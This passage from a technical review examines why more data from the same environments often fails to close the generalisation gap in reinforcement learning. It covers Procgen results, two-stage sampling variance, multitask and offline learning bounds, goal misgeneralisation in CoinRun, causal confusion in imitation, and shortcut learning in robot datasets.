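Miner and Heist show why this matters. The gap was 1.55 points in Miner and 1.54 in Heist, on similar scoring scales. In Miner, the agents averaged 7.48 on training levels and 5.93 on unseen ones, where random play scored about 1.2 on both. In Heist they averaged 4.42 and 2.88, but random play scored 3.54 and 3.15. One way to compare the games is to subtract the random return $F$ from each score and calculate the share of the agent's advantage that carries over:

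$$\frac{J_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{test}}}{J_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{train}}}$$

This ratio is about 0.76 for Miner, so the agents kept about three quarters of their advantage over random play when tested on unseen levels. For Heist the numerator is slightly negative, so the agents had no measurable advantage on unseen levels, even though the two games have nearly identical gaps.

The way an agent turns its policy into actions also affects the gap. An evaluator can draw actions according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. The Miner score of 5.93 came from drawing actions. When Keshari used the same trained networks but always took the most probable action, the score fell to 0.60, below random play in all six runs. In Heist it fell from 2.88 to 0.45. A likely reason is that an uncertain agent can repeat the same failing move indefinitely without some randomness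 to free it. FruitBot agents, however, did better with the most probable action.

Always taking the most probable action also shrank the gap, from 1.55 to 0.61 in Miner and from 1.54 to 0.71 in Heist, even though the agents played much worse. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects and found that eleven tested agents on unseen levels. All eleven drew actions at random when testing agents of this type, but nine did not set this explicitly where the code runs the evaluation. Mediratta and colleagues' code was not among the twelve.

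Keshari also trained agents on three of the games for 25 million steps, still with 200 levels. The table gives average returns with randomly drawn actions.

| Game | Training return, 8 million steps | Test return, 8 million steps | Training return, 25 million steps | Test return, 25 million steps | Random play, test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 | 18.35 | 29.98 | 27.87 | 1.67 |
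| FruitBot | 24.10 | 22.89 | 26.88 | 20.96 | −2.66 |
| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.15 |

The gap grew in all three games, but for different reasons. StarPilot agents improved by about half on unseen levels and by slightly more on familiar ones. FruitBot agents got worse on unseen levels, and Heist agents stayed at chance level. Looking only at the gap would hide how much the longer runs helped StarPilot agents on unseen levels.

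This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity, because the longer runs used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16 and made about 381 policy updates instead of 1,953. The agents also collected new data as they improved. Keshari's agents were weaker than standard ones at eight million steps. The Heist result doesn't seem peculiar to that set-up, though, since Keshari notes that Cobbe and colleagues' curve for unseen Heist levels ends near 2, also close to chance.

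The constant gap in the offline study is weaker evidence for methods that score close to random play. On the normalised scale, random play averaged about −0.07 on unseen levels of Keshari's eight games. Behavioural cloning averaged 0.24 over all 16 games, which is well above that, so its gap compares two levels of real skill. Batch-constrained Q-learning averaged only 0.05. Its score on new levels could hardly fall further, so its gap mostly reflects how well it plays the training levels. When cloning learned from a player's whole training history, it did about as badly as random play on both training and test levels.

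Small changes in individual games would be hard to detect. Mediratta and colleagues tested each trained model on 100 attempts. At the clone's 24% success rate on unseen Heist levels, that leaves a standard error of about four percentage points for one model. Averaging over five models and 16 games gives a much steadier figure, but it can hide differences between games. Longer training helped on new levels in StarPilot, for example, but not in Heist. The average gap could stay constant even if extra data helped in some games and did nothing in others. Separate curves for each game, with the score for random play marked, would help show whether this happened.

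## Why the number of environments limits what can be learned

Recording more play on the same 200 levels gives an agent more information about those levels but only a limited amount about others, much as interviewing more people in the same few villages tells a researcher only a limited amount about the rest of the country. Statisticians can calculate this limit exactly for a simple average. Learning theory extends the idea to trained policies, with less exact results.

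### Sampling in two stages

Suppose a laboratory wants to know the average return of one fixed policy over all the levels that a game can generate. It draws $m$ levels at random and then records $n$ attempts on each. The return of attempt $j$ on level $i$ is

$$X_{ij} = \mu + b_i + w_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all possible levels, $b_i$ is how much easier or harder level $i$ is than average, and $w_{ij}$ is the chance variation in attempt $j$ at that level. $B$ is the variance of $b_i$ between levels, and $W$ is the variance of $w_{ij}$ within a level.

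The laboratory estimates $\mu$ by averaging all $mn$ returns. That average includes $m$ independent level effects, which contribute a variance of $B/m$, and $mn$ independent pieces of luck, which contribute $W/(mn)$. Level effects and luck are uncorrelated, so the variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mn}$$

Raising $n$, the number of attempts per level, shrinks only the $W/(mn)$ term. With unlimited attempts, the laboratory would know the average return on each of its $m$ levels exactly, but not how typical those levels are.

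The table takes $B = 1$ and $W = 9$, so that luck matters much more than the choice of level.

| Levels | Attempts per level | Total attempts | Variance of the estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.0095 | 1,053 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.00545 | 1,835 |
| 200 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.005 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.005 | 2,000 |

One attempt on each of 2,000 levels gives as precise an estimate as unlimited attempts on 200 levels. The number 2,000 depends on the chosen values of $B$ and $W$, but some finite number of levels with one attempt each will always match unlimited attempts on 200.

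The last column gives the number of attempts, each on its own random level, that would be equally precise. Its formula uses the intraclass correlation $\rho = B/(B+W)$, the share of the total variance that lies between levels:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mn}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $m/\rho$. In the example $\rho$ is 0.1, so 200 levels are equivalent to at most 2,000 independent attempts. In Procgen the seed fixes everything except the player's choices, so a player who always makes the same choice in the same situation has $W = 0$ and $\rho = 1$. For that player, 200 levels are equivalent to exactly 200 independent attempts.

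Medical researchers face this ceiling when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials with a fixed number of clusters* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) works through a trial of breastfeeding support in a region with 40 midwifery teams, 20 per arm. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% would take 385 independent women per arm. If $\rho$ was 0.005, at the low end of earlier estimates, 22 women per team would be enough. If it was 0.07, at the high end, 20 teams could never provide more information than $20/0.07 \approx 286$ independent women, so the trial could not reach the equivalent of 385 however many women each team recruited. The smallest rise it could then reliably detect was about 12 percentage points, which would take 189 women per team.

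### From an average to a trained policy

The variance formula applies to estimating the mean return of a policy fixed in advance, so it only illustrates what can happen to a trained policy. For example, $B$ may be large because some levels are harder than others, even though the right way to play is the same in all of them. A policy could then learn everything it needs from a few levels, although the average return on those levels would be a poor estimate of the average over the whole game.

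The formula also leaves out a problem that training adds. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average return of a fixed policy on randomly drawn levels is an unbiased estimate of its return on the whole game. The estimate is too high on some draws and too low on others, but correct on average. Training biases the estimate upwards because it selects a policy for doing well on the drawn levels, and some of that success is luck in the draw.

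To estimate the effect roughly, suppose a million candidate policies have the same true return over the whole game, and the errors in their estimated returns are independent and normally distributed. If a learner picks the policy with the highest average return on the training levels, that average will exceed the policy's true return by up to about $\sqrt{2\ln 10^6} \approx 5.3$ standard errors. With the values in the table, this limit is 0.51 for 200 levels with ten attempts each, 0.37 for 200 levels with unlimited attempts, and 0.12 for 2,000 levels with unlimited attempts. Real policies resemble each other, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller, but it still depends on the number of levels in the same way.

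### Counting tasks and examples separately

Learning theorists turn this reasoning into bounds that hold for every policy or function the learner might choose. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) analysed a learner that sees several related tasks, such as recognising different handwritten characters, and uses them to narrow the set of functions it will consider for future tasks. The learner receives $m$ randomly drawn tasks and $n$ examples of each. Baxter calls the distribution that tasks come from the "environment", so one of these tasks corresponds to one game level.

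Baxter's theorem gives conditions under which the loss attainable on new tasks will, with probability $1-\delta$, exceed the loss on the training data by no more than $\varepsilon$. The number of tasks must satisfy

$$m \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8\,\mathcal{C}}{\delta}$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ measures how many distinguishably different options the learner has. The right-hand side doesn't contain $n$, so no number of examples per task makes up for too few tasks. There is a separate minimum for $n$, and this one can fall as tasks are added. For a neural network that learns features shared by all tasks, Baxter found that the required number of examples per task is of order $a + b/m$. Here $a$ is the number needed if the right features are already known, and $b$ reflects the complexity of the possible features. In this theory, more tasks can partly replace examples of each task, but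 the reverse does not hold.

The formula overestimates the number of tasks needed by far too much to be useful for planning an experiment. For a margin of 0.1 on a loss between 0 and 1, it gives more than 50,000 tasks for even the simplest learner. Yet Baxter describes an earlier experiment in which a distance measure trained on 400 Japanese characters worked for learning 2,600 others.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, made the contrast between old and new tasks explicit by proving one bound for each. Both bounds include an allowance for an unlucky sample. On the training tasks it is

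$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{mn}}$$

and on new tasks it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

With 200 tasks, 95% confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, going from 10 to 100 examples per task cuts the allowance on the training tasks from 0.13 to 0.04 but leaves it at 0.42 on new tasks. Similarly, the term for learning the shared features typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{mn}$ for the training tasks but only as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for new ones.

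Maurer and colleagues explain the difference with an extreme case in which every task consists of a single example, repeated. More examples of a task are then only copies, so the learner in effect has one observation per task. The comparison with agents is imperfect because Maurer and colleagues' learner receives $n$ examples of each new task before its test, whereas an agent gets no practice on an unfamiliar Procgen level.

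### What a policy remembers about its levels

Bertran and colleagues brought this kind of analysis to reinforcement learning by treating a whole level as one sample. They define a level, which they call an instance, as a fixed rule that maps any sequence of actions to a sequence of observations and rewards. A level therefore contains an enormous tree of possible trajectories but is only one draw from the level generator.

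Their bound depends on how much the trained policy has absorbed about its particular levels:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{train}}(\pi) - V(\pi)\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2\, I}{m}}$$

The left side is the average difference between the policy's expected return on its $m$ training levels and on the whole game. $C$ is the width of the range of possible returns, and $I$ is the mutual information between the set of levels and the policy, or how much someone could infer about the levels from the policy. The paper puts the absolute value inside the expectation, but that version can't hold in general, because a policy fixed in advance has $I = 0$ and its average return on a finite set of levels still varies by chance.

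The number of attempts per level can affect this bound only through $I$. Extra play may raise $I$ by revealing more of each level's peculiarities, in which case the bound gets looser as the data grow.

A hypothetical slot machine shows how harmful such memorising can be. Suppose it has 20 levers. The best pays out 60% of the time and the others 20%, so the best general policy is always to pull the best lever. Now suppose a seed fixes the machine's luck, so that each lever gives the same result at a given step on every attempt. At more than 99% of steps at least one lever pays, so a player who memorises which one will win almost every time. If the player picks at random among the paying levers and then replays those choices on a machine with different luck, the success rate falls to about 26%. Bertran and colleagues use a general form of this example to show that the best policy for a finite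 set of levels can be a poor policy for the game as a whole.

They found a milder version of this in CoinRun. Agents trained online on 500 levels for 256 million frames averaged 9.74 points on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500 levels and 9.05 on new ones. These agents also played more cautiously. On the 500 levels, where a typical attempt lasts 45 to 50 frames, they took almost five frames longer on average to reach the coin. Bertran and colleagues compare the agents trained on 500 levels to speedrunners, who know every hazard in advance.

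### A bound for offline reinforcement learning

The closest theoretical match to the Procgen experiments comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An experimenter draws $m$ environments at random and records $n$ trajectories in each. For any candidate policy, their algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of its return in each environment separately, then chooses the policy with the best average estimate. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

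$$\text{shortfall}(\hat{\pi}) \le 7\sqrt{\frac{2\log(6\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} U_i$$

The left side is the shortfall in average return over all environments compared with the best single policy $\pi^*$. This shortfall is different from the generalisation gap.

The square-root term accounts for seeing only $m$ environments. It grows with $\mathcal{N}$, the number of policies needed to approximate every candidate policy to within a fine tolerance, so it is larger for a more flexible learner. It does not depend on the number of trajectories $n$.

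The sum accounts for incomplete recordings. $U_i$ is the uncertainty in the algorithm's estimates for environment $i$, added up over the steps that $\pi^*$ would be expected to take in one attempt there. The recordings therefore need to cover the situations that a good general policy would meet. Wang and colleagues show that this part shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if rewards and transitions also have a known linear structure and the behaviour policy explores each environment well. Unlike $W/(mn)$, it doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, because the algorithm estimates returns in each environment from that environment's data alone.

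Wang and colleagues also note that the error term for seeing few environments can be made to depend on how much a policy's return varies between environments, much as $B$ does in the variance formula. If only one environment is possible, this term disappears, leaving an ordinary offline learning problem.

With 200 environments and 95% confidence, the square-root term is at least 1.5, even if a single policy could represent the whole class. The shortfall cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so the theorem does not constrain the shortfall in an experiment of Procgen's size. Even in that single-policy case, the term falls below 1 only with about 470 environments, and a realistic neural network would need vastly more.

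The algorithm also needs to know which environment each trajectory came from. Wang and colleagues prove that without those labels, the pooled data look as if they came from one averaged environment, and even unlimited data can lead to the wrong policy. In their example, two environments have the same single state and the same three actions. The data include two of the actions only in an environment where that action pays off, so both look reliable, but taking either one in both environments earns zero on average. The third action would earn 0.5 on average but looks worthless in the pooled data.

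Wang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why behavioural cloning did better than offline reinforcement learning in Procgen. Their example doesn't support that very well, since a policy cloned from the pooled recordings would choose the same two misleading actions. Procgen's levels also look different from one another on screen, so an agent can often tell them apart without labels.

### Distance to the nearest training task

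These sampling bounds assume that the test environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. The theorem behind Hidaoui and colleagues' experiments with teams makes no such assumption, and so it can apply to a warehouse larger than any in the training data. It bounds the regret on a test task, which is the return of the best policy for that task minus the return of the trained policy:

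$$\text{regret}(z_{\text{test}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L \min_i d(z_i, z_{\text{test}})$$

$\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the largest regret on any training task. The minimum is the distance from the test task to the nearest training task $z_i$, and $L$ limits how quickly returns can change with distance. Adding trajectories from the same tasks can lower $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ but does not change the distance to the nearest training task.

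The proof compares the test task with the nearest training task. Running the test task's best policy on the training task instead changes its return by at most $L$ times the distance between the tasks. The trained policy's return on the training task is within $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ of the best possible, so it is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ below the return of the test task's best policy there. Running the trained policy on the test task lowers its return by at most another $L$ times the distance, which accounts for the factor of 2.

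The argument assumes that, for every policy, including bad ones, the returns on two tasks differ by no more than $L$ times the distance between the tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that this smoothness assumption may fail when small design changes alter a task abruptly. For example, moving one wall in a maze can block the only route to the exit, so a policy that always succeeded now always fails. If distance were based on maze size, the distance between these two mazes would be zero, and no finite $L$ could satisfy the assumption.

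A stricter distance avoids this. Hidaoui and colleagues propose one that takes the largest difference in rewards and next-state probabilities over all states and actions. With that distance the assumption always holds, and $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is large enough, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. But two tasks that differ by a single moved wall are now very far apart, because in one spot the same action leads to different places. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem's bound on regret would then be at least 198 times the largest possible return, which is too large to rule anything out.

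A useful distance must lie between these extremes, and nobody has computed one for these tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues instead describe each task by two numbers, such as the number of shelves and robots in a warehouse, and measure how close the test tasks are to their nearest training tasks. This closeness increased as they added training tasks, but that was almost guaranteed, because adding a task can't increase the distance to the nearest one. The measurement therefore gives little support to the theorem, though it could help researchers choose which task to add next.

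### Why upper bounds do not prove a gap

These learning bounds are all upper limits on error. If part of a bound stays fixed as $n$ grows, the bound does not rule out a lasting gap, but the true error may be much smaller. Suppose that the same policy is best in every environment and that data from any one of them are enough to find it. Wang and colleagues' bound would still include its penalty for a small $m$, even though one environment would be enough.

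To show that a gap must persist, a theorem has to put a lower limit on error. *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (2020) supplies one for the worst case. Its main theorem considers $J$ possible tasks that differ from each other by at least a set amount. The learner sees $n$ examples from each of $m$ of them and must then estimate the answer to a task outside that set. If it gets no examples of the new task, its worst-case error $R$ satisfies

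$$R \ge \psi\left(1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 J}\right)$$

where $\psi$ is the loss from missing the answer by half the minimum difference, and $I$ is the information, in bits, that the training data give about which task comes next.

In this set-up, the training data can only rule out the tasks already seen, so $I$ is at most $\log_2\frac{J}{J-m}$ however large $n$ becomes. With 1,024 possible tasks and 200 in training, this limit is about 0.31 bits, and the error is at least 87% of $\psi$ even with unlimited examples from those 200 tasks.

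The result relies on tasks that reveal nothing about each other except that they differ. *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar worst-case result, that an agent can generalise efficiently only if its environments are strongly similar, such as by sharing an optimal policy. Likewise, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes generalising from a few contexts as impossible without enough structure or prior information. Procgen's levels have much in common, since each game keeps the same rules and goals throughout. These worst-case results therefore don't prove that the gap measured on Procgen was unavoidable, and how much of it remains depends on what the agent learns from the features its levels share.

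## What more data from the same environments cannot settle

Training levels may share coincidences as well as the rules of a game, and a policy that relies on a coincidence can score as well in training as one that relies on the rules. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots by demonstration, gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. One policy locates the cup, while another locates the bowl and reaches beside it, and both succeed every time. Another thousand demonstrations with the same arrangement would fit both policies equally well, but a few with the bowl somewhere else would rule out the policy that relies on the bowl.

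This problem is separate from the variance between environments. It would arise even if every level were equally hard.

### Cues that change from level to level

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that rely on parts of the screen that do not affect how the game works, in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where moving right earns reward. The pixels that most influenced the agents included the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target, because the display changes in step with progress through a familiar level. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

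Song and colleagues also analysed a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The state is a random list of $n$ numbers, $s$, and the correct action is $-s$, which cancels it. The agent sees two scrambled copies of the state. The scrambling in $W_c s$ is the same in every level, while the scrambling in $W_\theta s$ is different in each. In any single level, the policy

$$a = -\alpha\, W_c^\top (W_c s) - (1-\alpha)\, W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s)$$

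gives exactly $-s$ for every value of $\alpha$. In a new level, the second term no longer recovers the state, so only $\alpha = 1$ works.

The analysis averages over all possible states, which amounts to unlimited data from each level. If training starts with all weights at zero and the levels' scramblings don't overlap, gradient descent on $m$ levels gives the reliable copy a weight of $m/(m+1)$. The training cost falls to zero, but the average cost on new levels simplifies to

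$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\left(1 + \frac{nm}{p}\right)$$

where $p$ is the length of the level-specific copy. With $n = 10$ and $p = 1{,}000$, the cost is 1.26 after training on one level, 0.045 after ten and 0.001 after 100. An agent that does nothing has a cost of 5. If training starts from random weights with a standard deviation of 1, the policy keeps any weights that the training levels never test, and the cost after ten levels is about 50.

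The choice of network also affects which policy training finds. Song and colleagues trained a range of image-recognition networks on 100 CoinRun levels. To the nearest half point, most scored the full 10 points in training, but these same networks scored between 3 and 6.5 on new levels. A better network can therefore narrow the gap without new data. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes a later remedy, still notes that many policies may fit the observed data but few capture how the problem works.

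### The coin at the end of the level

Even in a very large set of levels, every level can share the same coincidence. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

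They then repeated the training with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Changing just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. The much larger number of levels with the coin at the right-hand wall had not had this effect.

Later work confirmed both results. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, ten times as many as Cobbe and colleagues' agents had needed to close the ordinary gap. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, presumably often because it lay in the agent's path. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of hazards. A separate study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of training levels was enough for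 agents to find coins anywhere in new ones.

The amount of variation needed depends on the game. In a maze where the agent looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues enlarged the corner region where the cheese could appear, and agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so more yellow lines could not have corrected the choice.

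The coin experiments don't directly explain the gap that Mediratta and colleagues measured, because that study's test levels came from the same generator as its training levels, so running right still led to the coin. Cues that change from level to level, like those in Sonic, are a more likely cause.

### Uncertainty as a hidden part of the state

A policy can be the best possible in training and still be a poor choice for new levels from the same generator. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. With enough training, it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy there. In new zoos, looking through the windows is better unless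 the robot can read at least 95% of unfamiliar maps.

To formalise this, let $D$ be everything that the agent's experience reveals about its training environments. Many possible worlds $M$ are consistent with $D$ but differ in what happens elsewhere. If $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of each, a policy's expected test return is

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

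This equals the return in a game where someone secretly draws a world at the start of each attempt and the agent has to act without knowing which. A decision process whose state is partly hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP because the agent's limited knowledge hides the state. Although the zoo map shows exactly where the otters are, a robot that can't read it reliably is in much the same position as one without a map.

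Once the data show what every action does in the training environments, more data from those environments leave $P(M \mid D)$ unchanged. A warm-up task used by Ghosh and colleagues meets this condition. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to guess which of ten labels is correct. After each wrong guess, it loses one point and guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times, so each picture is an environment. The researchers used 10,000 training pictures and filled the agent's memory in advance with the result of every label for every picture, so any further data from those pictures would have been duplicates.

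The agent used Q-learning and always chose the label with the highest estimated value. If that label was wrong, it chose the same one again, because the picture had not changed. This did no harm on training pictures, where the first guess was right, but on a new picture the agent could lose 20 points through one mistake. Two variants matched the agent's training performance and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

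Suppose that the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures and that the other nine labels are equally likely when it is wrong. A policy that keeps repeating its first guess loses an average of 2 points per picture, one that guesses at random after a wrong first guess loses about 0.9, and one that tries the remaining labels in turn loses 0.5. All three policies have the same training return.

If the agent can't remember its earlier guesses, the best policy chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. For two labels with chances of 80% and 20%, it guesses the more likely one two-thirds of the time. But Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding the same kind of randomness everywhere can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

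The best action under uncertainty may not be the best in any possible world. In another of their examples, two worlds are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first world and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and waiting earns 0. Waiting is the best choice for an agent that doesn't know which world it is in, but an expert who knew would never wait. Collecting more recordings of such experts would therefore never provide an example of waiting.

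Ghosh and colleagues built a training method on this idea and tested it on four Procgen games. The method trains four policies on different random resamples of the 200 training levels and penalises each for departing from their combined policy. On unseen levels, it outperformed PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained agent, while the new method avoided this decline. These agents learned online, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would help with fixed recordings.

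### Imitating the wrong cause

An agent trained by behavioural cloning can learn to rely on a misleading cue even if it never leaves its training environment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the clone brakes.

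To test this, they added the previous action to what the clone observed in two simulated control tasks and several Atari games, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. Clones without this cue approached the expert's return as the number of demonstrations grew, while clones with it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same return or failed to reach it. Every clone predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. In Pong, the clone with the cue made better predictions but played worse, so a check against held-out recordings from the same expert would have favoured the clone that played worse.

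De Haan and colleagues solved the problem by collecting a different kind of data. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, tested different subsets in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. In the control tasks, after a few dozen attempts, the agent earned nearly as much reward as a clone trained without the misleading cue.

Later remedies also added information that ordinary demonstrations lack:

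- *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no new interaction, but it assumes that the designer already knows the previous action is the misleading cue.
- *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find out which observations to hide.
- *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look.

The problem also occurs outside cloning. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that systems learning a reward function from human preferences pick up the wrong causes, even with large numbers of comparisons.

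Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning", because no remedy for one case has been shown to work for another. They also note a dissenting view that the failures come from cloned policies drifting into unfamiliar states.

Guo and colleagues prove that one form of the problem persists with any amount of data. They trained a small network to correct a large robot model, using moments when a human operator took over. The network's target is the operator's action minus the model's action. If the network also receives the model's action as an input, it can cancel that action out, and its task becomes equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. More data might improve the clone, but the clone would not use the large model's abilities. After they removed that input, two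 hours of human data raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53.3%.

### Shortcuts in robot datasets

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) looked for similar cues in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In a simulator, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

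To measure variety, Xing and colleagues used pretrained networks to convert the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, $x$. They defined the diversity of a sub-dataset $D_i$ as

$$\text{diversity}(D_i) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x, x' \sim D_i}\left[e^{-t\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}\right]}$$

This equals 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they become less alike. The constant $t$ determines how close two images must be to count as similar. The same calculation, with $x$ and $x'$ taken from different sub-datasets, measures the separation between them. The 27 sub-datasets examined were far less diverse than ordinary image collections, and their images formed distinct clusters with little overlap. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

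This structure allows a policy to infer the task from the camera angle. For two equally large sub-datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, Xing and colleagues calculate the strength of the association, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within the two sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each, $C = 0$ and the association is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, $C = 8$ and it falls to a third. The number of recordings doesn't enter the formula, so collecting more in the same proportions leaves the association unchanged.

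The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of diversity. However many viewpoints each sub-dataset has, the viewpoint still identifies which of the two a recording came from. The association falls only because that one bit of information becomes a smaller share of the total variety. Removing the association requires the sub-datasets to overlap, and in similar proportions. Suppose both contain the same two viewpoints and the same two tasks, but one uses the first viewpoint and the first task 90% of the time each, and the other uses them 10% of the time each. The association is then about 0.32, although the paper's bound for overlapping sub-datasets gives zero.

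Simulation experiments by Xing and colleagues support the broader argument. They paired each set of object positions with its own range of camera angles, then swapped the pairings for testing. Widening these ranges, or moving them closer together, made all three models they tried rely less on the camera angle. But when they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, the added variety made matters worse, and one model's success with new pairings fell to zero.

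They also fine-tuned a large pretrained model on a physical robot arm, with one object recorded from the left camera and another from the right. Human raters scored how often the robot followed the camera angle instead of the instruction, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Training data | Reliance on camera angle | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.20 |
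| Plus a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two objects, plus artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object added data as well as variety. But the artificial images also helped a good deal and needed no new demonstrations, so the extra volume is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had about ten trials.

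### A plateau across 150,000 scenes

More data can also stop helping when environments are plentiful. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports training a humanoid robot in simulation to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. The team collected 150,000 demonstrations in about as many indoor scenes, then tested cloned policies from 100 starting points that were new to them. Success rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, and was still 67% with 150,000. The standard error at 67% is nearly five percentage points, so the test could have missed a small further gain.

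Rayyan and colleagues attribute the plateau to information the learner lacked. A scripted controller produced the demonstrations by moving through fixed phases, such as reaching, descending, closing the gripper and lifting. It tracked the current phase and had the exact position of the bowl, while the policy received only the current camera images and the robot's own posture. Near a change of phase, almost identical observations could be paired with quite different actions, and the policy had no memory from which to infer the phase. It often tried to grasp the bowl from too far away.

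Reinforcement learning, with a reward only for fetching the bowl, raised success from 67% to 83%. When the agent started beside the bowl and only had to grasp it, success rose just from 75% to 79%, so most of the improvement came from the approach and the switch to grasping, as the explanation predicts. The same training barely helped the policy cloned from 5,000 demonstrations, which peaked at 42%. The larger set of demonstrations was therefore still useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

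The explanation is still an inference, because Rayyan and colleagues didn't train a policy that could see the phase or remember earlier images. They suggest that a short memory would probably let the policy partly recover the phase, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

A lack of environment diversity is an unlikely cause, since nearly every demonstration came from a new scene. The results also don't measure a generalisation gap, because all the success rates are for unseen starting points. Missing information should limit success in training scenes as well as new ones, whereas a misleading cue can leave training success high. Testing the cloned policy in some of its training scenes would help distinguish these two causes. If it also succeeded about 67% of the time there, recording the same controller in still more scenes would be unlikely to help.

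## When more data from the same environments does help

The ten million transitions that left the Procgen gap almost unchanged came from one skilled player on one set of levels, so most of them repeated what the first million already contained. A typical CoinRun attempt lasts about 50 steps, which means a million transitions over 200 levels amount to roughly 100 attempts per level, and ten million to roughly 1,000.

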